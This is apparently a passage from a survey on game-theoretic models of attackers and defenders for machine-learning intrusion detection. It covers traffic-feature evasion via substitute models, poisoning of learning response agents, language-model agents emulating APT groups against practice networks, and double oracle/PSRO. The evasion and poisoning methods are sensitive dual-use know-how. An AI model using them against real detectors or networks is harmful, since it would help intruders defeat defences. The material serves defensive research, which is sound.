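Intrusion detectors usually read summaries of connections, and the numbers in a summary depend on one another. For example, if a connection lasts 2 seconds and the attacker's machine sends 10 packets and receives 8, the summary shows 18 packets in total and 9 packets per second. If the attacker spreads the same packets over 4 seconds, the rate falls to 4.5. An attack that changes only the duration and leaves the rate at 9 produces a summary that no real connection could have.

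*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) builds these links into an attack on detectors for the Internet of Things, networks of connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. It sorts the features into three groups. The attacker can directly change the duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. The totals and rates change as a result. The number of packets and bytes that come back, the protocol and the port numbers stay fixed.

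The attacker in this study trains a substitute detector on similar data, without querying the real one. It then shifts each malicious connection's three adjustable features, alone or in combination, towards the average of normal traffic. A correction step keeps the values within valid limits. The attacker stops when the substitute labels the connection normal, then tries the altered record on the defender's detector.

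Debicha and colleagues tested this on two public datasets, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. Detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks by XGBoost, another tree-based model, fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoors fell from over 90% to under 10% with all four types of detector. Overall, each type still caught between 49% and 64% of the altered traffic on average. Creating an altered record took less than two seconds, and the changes in duration were small, at most 1.17 seconds on BoT-IoT.

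Debicha and colleagues gave the attacker a large advantage by splitting each dataset in half between the defender and the attacker, so the substitute learned from traffic recorded on the same network. The attacker's models and the defender's differed in performance by about 1% at most. An outsider who had to guess what the network looked like would probably build a worse substitute.

It is also unclear how much harm the altered attacks would still do. A flood of traffic works because it arrives quickly, and the attack most often evaded flood detection by changing only the duration. The slower flood might not overwhelm its target, even if its values are valid. Testing this would require sending the traffic and watching the target.

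Debicha and colleagues defended the detector by placing a filter in front of it. The filter consists of 13 small models, one per feature, which vote on whether somebody has altered the record. The better version raised average detection to between 63% and 74%. These figures are a best case for the defence, because the filter was trained on records altered by the same method the attacker used, and the attacker did not adapt to it.

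### Training on examples that could not exist

Realistic attacks generate examples slowly, and a defender needs many of them to retrain a model. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore tested whether quick, unrealistic examples could replace realistic ones. They hardened models for three tasks on unrealistic examples, attacked those models with a realistic method, and compared them with models hardened on the same number of realistic examples.

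| Task | Unrealistic attack, seconds per example | Realistic attack, seconds per example | Did unrealistic examples protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | 0.15 | 0.57 to 0.70 | Partly |
| Detecting botnet traffic | 0.12 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Detecting Windows malware | 0.002 | 45.3 | No |

In the text and malware tasks, adding more unrealistic examples did not close the gap. To find out why, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved examples. They also compared the attacks' "aggressiveness", which is the distance from the original example to the altered one, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker is aiming for. In the botnet task, the unrealistic attack moved examples in much the same directions as the realistic one, and about as far. In the malware task, it moved them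 in other directions and much less far, so the model learned to resist changes that the real attacker never made.

The botnet result is encouraging, but the realistic attack in that task also works on features. It keeps the features consistent with one another but does not rebuild any traffic. The malware attack is a harder test because it alters actual program files, and the examples that were easier to generate failed there.

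In a game, the payoff of a defender's move such as "retrain on altered malware" can therefore be misleading. If both sides use unrealistic examples, the defender improves each round against an attacker that does not exist. Realistic examples take much longer to produce, however. At 45.3 seconds each, making 10,000 of them one after another takes more than five days, compared with 20 seconds for 10,000 unrealistic ones. Twenty rounds of retraining, with 10,000 new realistic examples each, would take over three months. A researcher can run the searches in parallel or use fewer examples, but a menu of attacks measured once on real files may be the only practical choice for malware.

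### What a change costs the attacker

An attacker who could change anything for free would always win, so the game needs a price. A simple payoff for an evasion attempt is

U = V · [1 if the attack evades detection, otherwise 0] − c · ‖δ‖ − q · n,

where V is the value of getting through, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, c is the price per unit of change, n is the number of test inputs the attacker submits to the detector, and q is the price of each. Instead of setting q, a researcher can fix a query budget, an upper limit on n.

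Most evasion methods minimise the size of the change, a convention from attacks on images, where the altered picture should look the same to a person. Schroeder de Witt, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, argue that size is the wrong thing to penalise in network traffic. Their example is the operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, who wants to hide the commands sent to those machines. The operator can compress or encrypt the messages, or switch to one of many freely available protocols. As long as enough information gets through, even a large change is almost no disadvantage to the operator, so c is close to zero. The attacker's problem is to find any change that evades detection and keeps the flow of information above some minimum.

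Schroeder de Witt and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure the costs. It is plausible for botnet commands, because they need little bandwidth and the sender controls both ends of the connection. The attacker in the study by Debicha and colleagues controls only one end and so cannot alter the packets that come back. An attacker who floods a server or copies a large database has even less freedom, because the attack depends on volume and speed. The hypothesis has some independent support for malware, where Pierazzi and colleagues also found that a limit on the size of the change in feature space matters less once the attacker works on real programs.

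Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built an attack learner called FAST to generate changes of any size to malicious connection records. An earlier method by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues used Q-learning to alter one feature at a time, which is slow when the changes are large. FAST takes a record and outputs the whole change in one step. Its reward is 1 if the detector labels the result harmless and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning gradually improves its choices.

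They tested it on traffic from Locked Shields, a large annual cyber defence exercise in Tallinn in which one team tries to set up a botnet inside networks that others defend. The detector was a LightGBM model that read 20 features. After a million training steps, FAST had these success rates, with the size of the change measured relative to each feature's normal variation:

| Largest change allowed | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
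|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records that fooled the detector | 0.84% | 1.2% | 14.9% | 63.6% | 97.1% |

Even small changes were enough to defeat the detector almost every time. The experiment supports the claim that FAST works, but it provides little evidence about whether large changes are easy to make, because it penalised them. The reward also does not depend on whether the altered features are consistent with each other, so some of the successful records may describe impossible traffic.

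FAST also needs many queries, which the argument leaves out of the payoff. Each training step submits one altered record and checks whether it got through, and training takes a million queries in all. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the attacker. The probability of going unnoticed would be 0.93 after seventy queries and 0.37 after a thousand. After the 25,000 that a typical attack needed on Lowd and Meek's smaller spam filter, exposure would be practically certain. An attacker using FAST would therefore have to train it on a private copy of the detector, and how well the attack worked would depend on how good the copy was. A defender can also watch for probing, so the queries are part of the game too.

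The penalty an attacker incurs for each change also determines where repeated play ends up. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues retrained a detector on records altered by Apruzzese's method. After one round of retraining, new attacks that used the same method and were limited to five changes mostly failed. The contest could end there if the penalty for larger changes were high enough to make the attacker give up, but with no penalty the attacker makes a larger change and the contest continues. A simulation that sets this penalty too high could therefore make one round of retraining look like a solution when it isn't.

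### An attacker that learns while the defender does

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also argue that the contest is general-sum, because both sides want the network to keep running. Heavy disruption could prompt the defender to shut the network down, and the defender may tolerate some infections if it still works.

In their game, CyberMARL, the attacker searches for altered records that fool the defender, as in FAST, but the defender is learning at the same time. Successful records go into a shared store. The defender trains on a mixture of records from this store, normal traffic and unaltered attacks, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct label. Because the records reach the defender with a delay, a record that fooled an earlier version of the detector may not fool the current one, and one side's reward is only loosely tied to the other's loss. The rewards in the published experiment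 do not include the shared interest in a working network, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe adding it as a possible extension.

In the run that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report, 10% of the defender's records came from the store and 40% were normal traffic. The attacker soon learned to fool the defender reliably, but then its success suddenly collapsed. The defender recovered for a while before its reward dropped to about 0.4. The researchers could not explain why it settled there, but they suspect that the defender's network started from an unstable point. If the other half of the records were attacks, as the description suggests, a defender that labelled everything malicious would have earned 0.6. The final reward of 0.4 therefore looks more like a failure of the learning algorithm than a stable outcome between two capable opponents.

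They looked for signs that attackers and defenders had adapted to each other in the real exercises. A detector trained on the 2017 traffic scored 0.985 on traffic from the same year and 0.968 on traffic from 2018. But the normal traffic had also changed between the two years, and they had too little information about the teams' methods to say why the score fell.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conjecture that automated attack and defence might lead to what they call "Whitelisting Hell". If attackers can move freely through the space of traffic features, a defender cannot list all the bad regions, so it might permit only a few narrow bands of traffic, change them over time and drop everything else. An attacker would then have to predict the permitted bands and fit its messages inside them. The paper presents no experiment in which the two sides reach this outcome. The exercise data suggest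 one reason for defenders to avoid it, because normal traffic also changes and narrow bands would block some of it.

An attacker may also exploit the way a detector learns. Neural networks tend to get worse at tasks that no longer appear in their training data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An attacker could keep to one style of traffic until the detector could no longer recognise the others, then switch back to one of those. One remedy is to keep a small store of old examples for retraining. A fixed menu of moves can represent this attack only if its success rates depend on what the detector has processed recently.

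### False readings for response agents

A response agent chooses actions based on readings about the network, so an attacker can mislead it with false readings without changing its code. If the agent has finished learning, a false reading can cause a bad decision but doesn't change the agent's policy. If the agent is still learning, false readings also enter its training data, and it can keep making bad decisions after the readings are correct again.

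Experiments on this in software-defined networks date from 2018 and 2019. In the earlier one, the attacker falsified two of the agent's readings at each training step. Han and colleagues found that falsifying readings still worked when the attacker could corrupt only the first three steps of each training episode. The attack worked better when the attacker knew the sequence of actions a fully trained agent would take and steered the agent away from it. Luring the agent towards a particular bad action was less effective.

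Han and colleagues also tried a simple countermeasure. Whenever the agent deliberately chose an action and earned a positive reward, they increased the reward by 5% to encourage it to stick with actions that had worked. This made the agent much less vulnerable in the 32-node network, but did not work well in a larger network.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) tests an attacker that can see only part of a network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The attacker knows 34 of the nodes in one set-up and 51 in the other. It trains a substitute agent on the part it can see and uses that agent to choose the false readings. It can falsify readings for only a few selected nodes, and no more than two in each direction per step.

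Without poisoning, the best policies preserved 92 nodes in the first set-up and 82 in the second. Under the strongest attack, the agent lost the critical server in almost every run. Attackers who could see more of the network generally did more damage, because their substitutes resembled the real agent more closely. Falsifying more readings per step did not always increase the damage. An attacker with six clean nodes that it could mark as compromised did more damage by falsifying one node in each direction per step than by falsifying two, probably because falsifying one let it poison more steps.

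The defence in this study applies the attack's method in reverse. For each new set of readings, the defender checks every node to find those whose readings, if reversed, would most increase the agent's estimate of its preferred action. It reverses those readings and trains the agent on the corrected set. This reduced losses of the critical server to less than 30% of runs on average, even when the defender guessed the number of false readings wrongly. In runs without an attack, the agent usually still learned the best actions. Training was much slower, however, because the defender had to check every node at every step.

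The attacker in these runs did not know about the defence. An attacker who did could choose false readings that the defence would not correct, or make the defender "correct" readings that were true. The 2018 paper left such attackers for further study, and the 2019 experiment does not include them either. The 2025 game *CyGym* also includes a milder form of poisoning, in which the attacker contaminates the training data just by being active.

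Han and colleagues (2019) state that detection was not the focus of these experiments. In a fuller game, the attacker would have to evade the detector on a compromised machine to make it look clean, with a success rate taken from a menu or a search. It would also have to trigger a false alarm to make a clean machine look compromised.

Linking the detectors to the response agents could change the results even without poisoning. Han and colleagues reported that the detection rate made no obvious difference to their agents as long as it stayed at about 75% or higher. The detectors that Debicha and colleagues attacked fell below that level, catching 49% to 64% of altered traffic on average. The comparison is rough because those rates are for single connections, not whole machines.

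## Giving the attacker realistic aims, knowledge and limits

Penalties for changes and queries limit what a simulated attacker can do, but the researcher still has to decide what the attacker wants, what it knows and how well it chooses its moves. An optimal attacker knows the defence and always makes the move with the highest payoff, whereas a realistic one has the aims, information and habits of the people likely to attack the network and makes similar mistakes.

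Simulating the optimal attacker shows how badly a defence could fail, which matters to a vendor whose product thousands of criminals will study. A company with a limited budget needs to know how many attacks the defence will probably stop next year, and simulating the realistic attacker gives that estimate. The worst case is a poor forecast because most attackers are weaker than the optimal one, but the estimate is no guarantee, since next year's attackers may be stronger than expected.

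The optimal attack also depends on the attacker's aim. Under the shutdown rule, the thief's best choice was to steal quietly, whereas a saboteur would set off alarms on purpose and do the defender more harm. An attacker that maximises its own payoff is therefore certain to cause the defender's worst case only if it gains whatever the defender loses.

### How many attackers can adapt

In the equilibrium for detectors A and B, every attacker could alter the malware and knew the defender's probabilities. Suppose that only a share w of attackers can do this, and the rest send the plain attack whatever the defender does. If the defender runs A with probability p, the plain attack is caught at a rate of 0.95p + 0.90(1 − p), or 0.90 + 0.05p. The adaptive attackers send whichever altered version has the lower detection rate, as before. The overall detection rate is

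D(p) = (1 − w)(0.90 + 0.05p) + w · min(0.70 − 0.50p, 0.30 + 0.50p).

Up to p = 0.4, both parts rise with p, so the defender should run A at least that often. Above 0.4, running A more often catches more plain attacks and fewer altered ones. For each unit of p, the overall rate changes by

0.05(1 − w) − 0.50w = 0.05 − 0.55w.

This is positive when w is below 1/11 (about 9%), so the defender should then run A all the time. When w is above 1/11, the change is negative and p = 0.4 is best.

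| Share of attackers who adapt | A alone | A with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.913 | 0.899 |
| 1/11 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 20% | 0.800 | 0.836 |

The detectors are the same in every row, but the recommendation changes with the share of attackers who adapt. Few organisations could say whether that share is 5% or 20%.

A defender who can't estimate w can compare the two possible mistakes. Mixing the detectors when nobody adapts lowers the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.92. Running A alone when everybody adapts lowers it from 0.50 to 0.20, a loss ten times as large. This favours the mixture unless the defender has good reason to think adaptive attackers are rare.

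The threshold also depends on the attackers' aims and knowledge. If a missed attack by an adaptive attacker does ten times as much harm as a missed plain attack, the defender should start mixing when w exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Adaptive attackers who know nothing about the defender's choice might send the two altered versions equally often. Each detector then catches half of these attacks and, for every w, A alone is at least as good as any mixture.

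### Forecasting an attacker whose aims are unknown

These calculations assume that the defender knows what the attackers want and can do. Game models usually make the stronger assumption of common knowledge, meaning that each side knows all the parameters of the game, including the other side's payoffs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, David Rios Insua, Roi Naveiro and colleagues object that attackers try to conceal this information, yet most research since the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues has kept the assumption.

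In a Stackelberg game, the defender needs to know more about its opponent than the attacker does. The attacker can observe what the defender does and respond without knowing the reasons for it, but the defender has to predict that response, which requires knowing the attacker's payoffs and the attacker's own estimates of success. A Bayesian game, like the one in *CyGym*, requires less knowledge, but Rios Insua and colleagues consider such games unrealistic too, because both sides must still agree on the probability of each attacker type.

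They propose adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender treats the attacker's decision as an uncertain event and forecasts it. The method has three steps:

1. The defender writes down the attacker's decision problem: the possible attacks, the value of each outcome to the attacker (u), and how likely the attacker thinks each outcome is (q). The defender doesn't know u and q, and so assigns a probability distribution F to them.
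2. The defender draws many possible attackers from F and works out the best attack for each one against a given defence d. The fraction of draws in which attack a comes out best is the forecast P(a | d).
3. The defender repeats this for every available defence and picks the one with the highest expected payoff, Σ P(a | d) · U(a, d), where U(a, d) is the defender's payoff when attack a meets defence d.

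In the example of the two detectors, suppose an attack that gets through is worth V to the attacker, and altering the malware costs c. The defender knows neither number, but guesses that c/V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3. If the defender openly runs A, the plain attack gets through 5% of the time and the version altered to evade A gets through 80% of the time. Altering the malware therefore raises the attacker's expected gain by 0.75V before subtracting c, so it is worthwhile when c/V is below 0.75, which has a probability of 0.25 under the defender's guess. The forecast detection rate for A is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.76.

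Against the mixture, the best altered version gets through half the time and the plain attack 8% of the time, so only 14% of the simulated attackers bother to alter anything. The share of adaptive attackers, which was fixed at w above, now depends on the defence. The table also shows the forecast if the defender guesses that c/V lies between 0 and 20:

| Defence | Forecast detection rate, c/V from 0 to 3 | Forecast detection rate, c/V from 0 to 20 |
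|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| B alone | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| A with probability 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The defender's forecast is harder to make when neither side can see the other's choice. The attacker must guess the defence, so the defender has to forecast that guess, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Rios Insua and colleagues would continue this chain until the defender has no information left, and then use a distribution that favours no particular answer.

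A defender can also use adversarial risk analysis to label a single input. The defender considers many possible attacks, weights each by its probability, works out what the original input would have been under each, and chooses the label with the best average payoff. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, allowed for one known adversary.

Defenders rarely have the data to fill in F. Spreading the probability evenly doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on the range chosen. Both ranges in the table are evenly spread, yet the recommendation is the mixture for one and A for the other. A game with known payoffs also relies on a guess about the attacker, but the guess is presented as a fact. Using F makes the guess explicit, so other people can see it and vary it.

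### What cyber games assume about attackers

In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 technical papers to find out why, as far as they know, security teams scarcely use game theory. They searched Google Scholar for work from 2017 to 2022 and for highly cited work of any date. They judged each model on how well it captures the real contest ("efficacy of modeling") and on whether a defender could obtain the information needed to compute the recommended strategy ("practicality of solutions").

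The models were much alike. Five standard types of game made up 74% of them, 76% had only two players, and 79% used a Nash equilibrium or a close variant as the solution. Most assumed that each side knows the other's possible actions and payoffs. No paper fully stated what each player has to know. Collins and colleagues especially criticise games about advanced persistent threats, well-resourced groups that break into a network, stay hidden and work towards a chosen target in stages. They argue that a defender facing a stealthy attacker cannot have a complete list of that attacker's moves.

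They trace part of the trouble to a change in how equilibria are used. Classical game theory uses an equilibrium to predict what players will end up doing, and no player has to compute it. A security team that wants to deploy an equilibrium strategy has to compute it in advance, which requires knowing the whole game, including the attacker's payoffs.

An example that Collins and colleagues take from early work on intrusion detection shows how much this matters. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

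| | Attacker attacks | Attacker waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender raises an alarm | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Defender does nothing | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

One objection is that nothing justifies making a false alarm 20% as bad as a breach, but the attacker's payoffs are a bigger problem. If the defender raises an alarm with probability r, the attacker's expected payoff is −r + 5(1 − r) for attacking and 0 for waiting. The two are equal at r = 5/6, which is the defender's equilibrium strategy. If an undetected attack is worth 1 to the attacker instead of 5, r falls to 1/2. The recommended alarm rate therefore depends only on the attacker's payoffs, which the defender is least able to measure, and not on the defender's own.

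Bayesian games do better, but Collins and colleagues found that these games usually include only two possible sets of payoffs. They recommend building models around existing measurements, such as severity scores for software flaws, and estimating the cost of an attack from available data on exploit costs. That would help more with estimating the attacker's costs than their gains. Their search for recent papers ended in 2022, so their review covers little of the newer work on games in which both sides learn their policies.

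### Which flaws to patch first

An attacker model can change practical decisions, such as which flaws to patch. No organisation can fix every flaw at once, and a natural way to compare rules for choosing which to fix first is to replay past intrusions and count how many each rule would have blocked.

Suppose two flaws, X and Y, give access to the same file server, and a third, Z, is the only way into the payroll database. In 100 recorded intrusions, 70 attackers used X to reach the file server and 30 used Z to reach the database. The defender can patch only one flaw. Replaying the records keeps each attacker on the recorded path, so patching X appears better because it blocks 70 intrusions. But attackers who find X closed can switch to Y, so patching X may stop nobody. Patching Z is the better choice because it stops the 30 attackers who have no other route to the database.

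The attacker's target matters as much as the route. *VulnGym* (2026) tests three patching rules against simulated campaigns by advanced persistent threats. One rule prioritises the flaws with the highest standard severity scores, another the best-connected machines, and the third the machines most important to the organisation. Patching by severity or connections barely reduced the attackers' success, even when the defender put in more effort. Patching by importance worked better because it focused on the part of the network that held the databases, though it helped less against APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence.

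The severity rule did poorly partly because attackers often don't exploit the flaws with the highest scores. *VulnGym* also warns against judging a rule by the number of compromised machines, since a rule can lower that number by protecting machines the attacker doesn't need. The importance rule's success depends on the attacker wanting what the defender values most. A botnet operator who will take any machine with an internet connection would test the rule differently.

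### How real attackers evade models

A forecast should also reflect the methods attackers use. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that research on adversarial machine learning has drifted from practice. The team included academics and researchers from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence. One member, Fabio Pierazzi, had helped build the attack on Android malware classifiers.

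They reviewed the research literature and examined 100 phishing pages that they class as evasive, along with the entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. They conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics to get past machine learning, although research concentrates on powerful algorithms. The hackers on VirusTotal also use simple tactics.

Later work on intrusion detectors makes a stronger claim. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is even harder because modern models change over time, which it criticises earlier reviews for ignoring. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients or easily query it, and that links between traffic features rule out many changes. It considers blind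 changes, which need no knowledge of the model and no queries, the most practical attack. It uses this argument to support its own proposal to do without resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks.

However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence about skilled attackers. A group that computed gradients on a private copy of a detector would leave behind only the altered malware, and an analyst who found it would have trouble telling how the group had chosen the changes.

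Attackers may also be able to do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) attacks a malware detector by using gradients to choose which positions in a file to change, then trying many candidates. In reply to the claim that real attackers don't work this way, the paper suggests that an attacker could run much the same search by picking changes at random, testing them and keeping the best one. The paper assumes this would work, and it would probably take more trials, because the gradient directs the search to the most useful positions.

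Simple attacks can do a lot of damage. In a test by Rios Insua and colleagues, spammers added a single word that is common in legitimate mail, and the average share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%. The simple traffic attack of Debicha and colleagues also defeated some detectors. A realistic attacker may therefore defeat the defence with fewer tools than an optimal attacker would have. A simulation meant as a forecast should at least let the attacker make blind changes and try a small number of test inputs. Giving the attacker the model's gradients is appropriate in a worst-case test, or in a forecast for a product that attackers can buy and take apart.

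### Language models in the attacker's role

An attacker built on a large language model can also improvise without solving an optimisation problem, by reading the output of each command and deciding what to try next. Older tools for imitating known hacker groups, such as CALDERA from the American non-profit MITRE, apply techniques from a catalogue, and many of their successors run fixed procedures whatever the defender does.

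In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used such agents to imitate five groups: three Russian groups, including APT28, one Chinese group and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The attacker was always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Its instructions for each group came from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that have used them. The agents attacked two practice networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military organisation.

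A second agent defended the network. It had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten firewalls before the attack began. It then watched for alerts, blocked addresses and locked accounts. The defender was also Opus 4.6 in some runs, and in others a security model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work. Each session lasted about six hours.

The attackers broke into the company network in all ten experiments, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military network, all ten experiments ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the group being imitated nor the defender's model changed this pattern. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agent took over Velociraptor, the tool the defender used to manage its machines, and sent its own commands through it, although none of the instructions mentioned this method.

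The agents are less convincing as forecasts of particular groups. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used on the company network appeared in the catalogue's entry for the group they were imitating. But the agents had been given those entries as instructions, so the figure mostly measures how well they followed instructions. The entries also describe only what a group has done before. And if agents playing different groups keep using the same technique, five profiles give a defender less variety than five real groups would. Balassone and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that investigators will find it harder to identify attackers by their techniques.

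The military result is also hard to interpret. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an attacking agent that faced no defender needed about 48 hours to take over the military network fully, compared with 4 hours for the company network. In the new experiments the attacker had five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. They may be right, but every experiment included a defender, so we can't tell how much the defender limited the attackers and how much the difficulty of the network did. Each of the 20 combinations of five groups, two networks and two defender models was also run only once, so there is no way to tell a real difference between groups from luck.

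The break-ins are still useful evidence of what an automated attacker can do, since a single success shows that an attack is possible. Real attackers have also started to use language models. Balassone and colleagues cite a Google Threat Intelligence Group report on at least five malware families, linked to APT28 and others, that use language models to write or disguise code during an attack.

In a game, such an agent can stand in for a capable attacker, but it is not guaranteed to play a best response. Its instructions and training shape what it tries, and a failed attack may only mean that it overlooked something. It is also slow. Training a policy by reinforcement learning can take many thousands of practice runs, and 10,000 sessions of six hours each would take almost seven years if run one after another.

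## Computing attackers and defenders that adapt to each other

An agent built on a language model shows what one capable attacker might do. To find out where repeated adaptation leads, a researcher needs a procedure that improves the attacker and the defender in turn, and a way to tell when to stop.

### Attack, retrain, attack again

The simplest procedure is to attack the detector, retrain it on the attacks that got through, and attack the retrained detector. In the example of detectors A and B, suppose retraining means switching to whichever detector better catches the latest attack. The defender starts with A, and the attacker sends the version altered to evade A, which A catches at a rate of 0.20. The defender switches to B, which catches that version at a rate of 0.70. The attacker then sends the version altered to evade B, which B catches at a rate of 0.30. The defender goes back to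 A, which catches that version at a rate of 0.80, and the attacker goes back to the version altered to evade A.

The rates repeat in the order 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80 for as long as the loop runs. A researcher will report 0.70 or 0.80 if the loop stops just after retraining, and 0.20 or 0.30 if it stops just after an attack.

The loop cycles because each side responds only to the opponent's latest move. Dalvi's spammers cycled similarly through innocent-looking words. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to research on co-evolution, in which competing populations of programs evolve side by side. A trait that seems useless in one generation can disappear and then be needed later, so researchers in that field kept archives of old strategies.

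With an archive, each side must decide how much weight to give each old strategy. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each side computes a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) states that the exploitability of these averages shrinks to zero in two-player zero-sum games, but this can take many rounds. In our example, the delay is partly due to equal weighting, because the defender would keep preparing for the plain attack long after any sensible attacker had dropped it.

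### Double oracle

Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving the game restricted to the strategies found so far. Each side has an oracle, which is any procedure that returns a best response to a given opponent.

1. Start with one or more strategies for each side.
2. Write down the payoff for every pair of these strategies and compute a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.
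3. For each side, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. If neither side can gain by switching to its best response, stop. Otherwise, add the new strategies and go back to step 2.

Starting from detector A and the plain attack, the run looks like this:

| Round | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Detection rate | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A against the plain attack | 0.95 | Malware altered to evade A, caught at 0.20 |
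| 2 | A against malware altered to evade A | 0.20 | Detector B, which catches 0.70 |
| 3 | B against malware altered to evade A | 0.70 | Malware altered to evade B, caught at 0.30 |
| 4 | A with probability 0.4, against both altered versions equally often | 0.50 | None |

In the third round, B looks like the best defence. It catches 0.90 of the plain attacks and 0.70 of the altered ones, the only attacks in the restricted game. A researcher who ran out of computing time at this point would deploy B and expect a detection rate of at least 0.70. The search in step 3 covers the full game and finds an attack that lowers B's detection rate to 0.30.

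In the fourth round the two mixtures are the Nash equilibrium of the full game, so the search finds nothing better and the loop stops.

By then the restricted game contains every strategy, so the algorithm has saved no work. It is useful when the full game has far more strategies than are needed for the equilibrium.

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) sets out a short proof that double oracle reaches an equilibrium. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, and every round except the last adds at least one, so the algorithm must stop. It stops when both best responses are already in the restricted game. Neither side can then gain by switching, so the current mixtures are an equilibrium. The proof needs a finite game, exact equilibria of the restricted games and exact best responses.

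Double oracle can also take a very large number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm demonstrate this with a game in which two players each choose a number. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players choose the highest number allowed. But the best response to 5 is 6, and the best response to 6 is 7, so double oracle moves up one number at a time. If the players choose their numbers bit by bit without seeing each other's choices, k bits give 2ᵏ possible numbers. This small partially observable stochastic game then takes on the order of 2ᵏ rounds to solve, or about a million for 20 bits.

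A security game could have the same structure if the best reply to each detector were a slightly better disguise, and the best reply to that disguise were a slightly better detector. Zhang and Sandholm report that double oracle is usually much faster in practice, needing only tens or hundreds of rounds even in very large games. This finding comes from games people have already tried, and nobody can tell in advance whether double oracle will be as fast on a new one.

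### Training the responses

A network game has too many policies to list and compare. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead trains a policy for each side to respond to the other side's mixture of policies, usually by reinforcement learning. That mixture stays fixed during training, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

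According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO generalises double oracle in two other ways. It estimates the restricted game's payoffs by simulation, and it lets the researcher train each new policy against a mixture other than the Nash equilibrium. For example, PSRO becomes fictitious play if the researcher weights all old policies equally.

Approximate responses make the stopping test less reliable. Double oracle stops when no better strategy exists, but PSRO stops when training fails to find one, perhaps because the training run was too short. The gain from the best policy found is only a lower bound on what a player could gain. Frans Oliehoek and colleagues coined the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a result that a search with a given amount of computing has failed to improve on. If training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists, PSRO eventually reaches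 an equilibrium of a finite game, but the researcher may not know when it has.

An extra round can make the defence worse, because the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium can rise from one round to the next. In the worst case, it rises until the last round. A team that has to stop early should therefore test the defences from several rounds against newly trained attackers before choosing one.

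New policies can also fit the current equilibrium too closely. In the last round of the two-detector example, the attacker's mixture contains no plain attacks. A third detector trained against that mixture would have no examples of plain malware and might fail to recognise it. The plain attack is still in the restricted game, so if the detector does fail, the next equilibrium can include that attack again. The archive therefore limits the damage from forgetting to a wasted round or two. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this waste by giving every old strategy at least a small probability during training.

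### Where evasion and poisoning fit in

The attack methods of adversarial machine learning belong in step 3, when the attacker looks for a best response. For evasion, the defender's current mixture consists of detectors 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities σ₁, σ₂, σ₃. Starting from a malicious program z, the attacker looks for the transformation T that maximises

Σ σⱼ · V · [1 if detector j labels T(z) harmless, otherwise 0] − cost of T.

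If all the detectors have gradients, the attacker can follow the weighted average of those gradients. Otherwise it can try permitted changes and keep the ones that raise its total payoff. The best transformation it finds, or a policy that generates such transformations, becomes a new attacker strategy in the restricted game.

Suppose such a search finds a third altered version of the malware, which A catches at a rate of 0.45 and B at 0.40. The mixture of the two detectors catches it at a rate of only 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.42, so double oracle would not have stopped at 0.50. In the new equilibrium, the defender runs A with probability 6/11, the attacker sends the new version with probability 10/11, and the detection rate is 0.43. The earlier result of 0.50 was correct only for a fixed set of three attacks. The defender's best response to the new attack could in turn be a newly trained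 detector.

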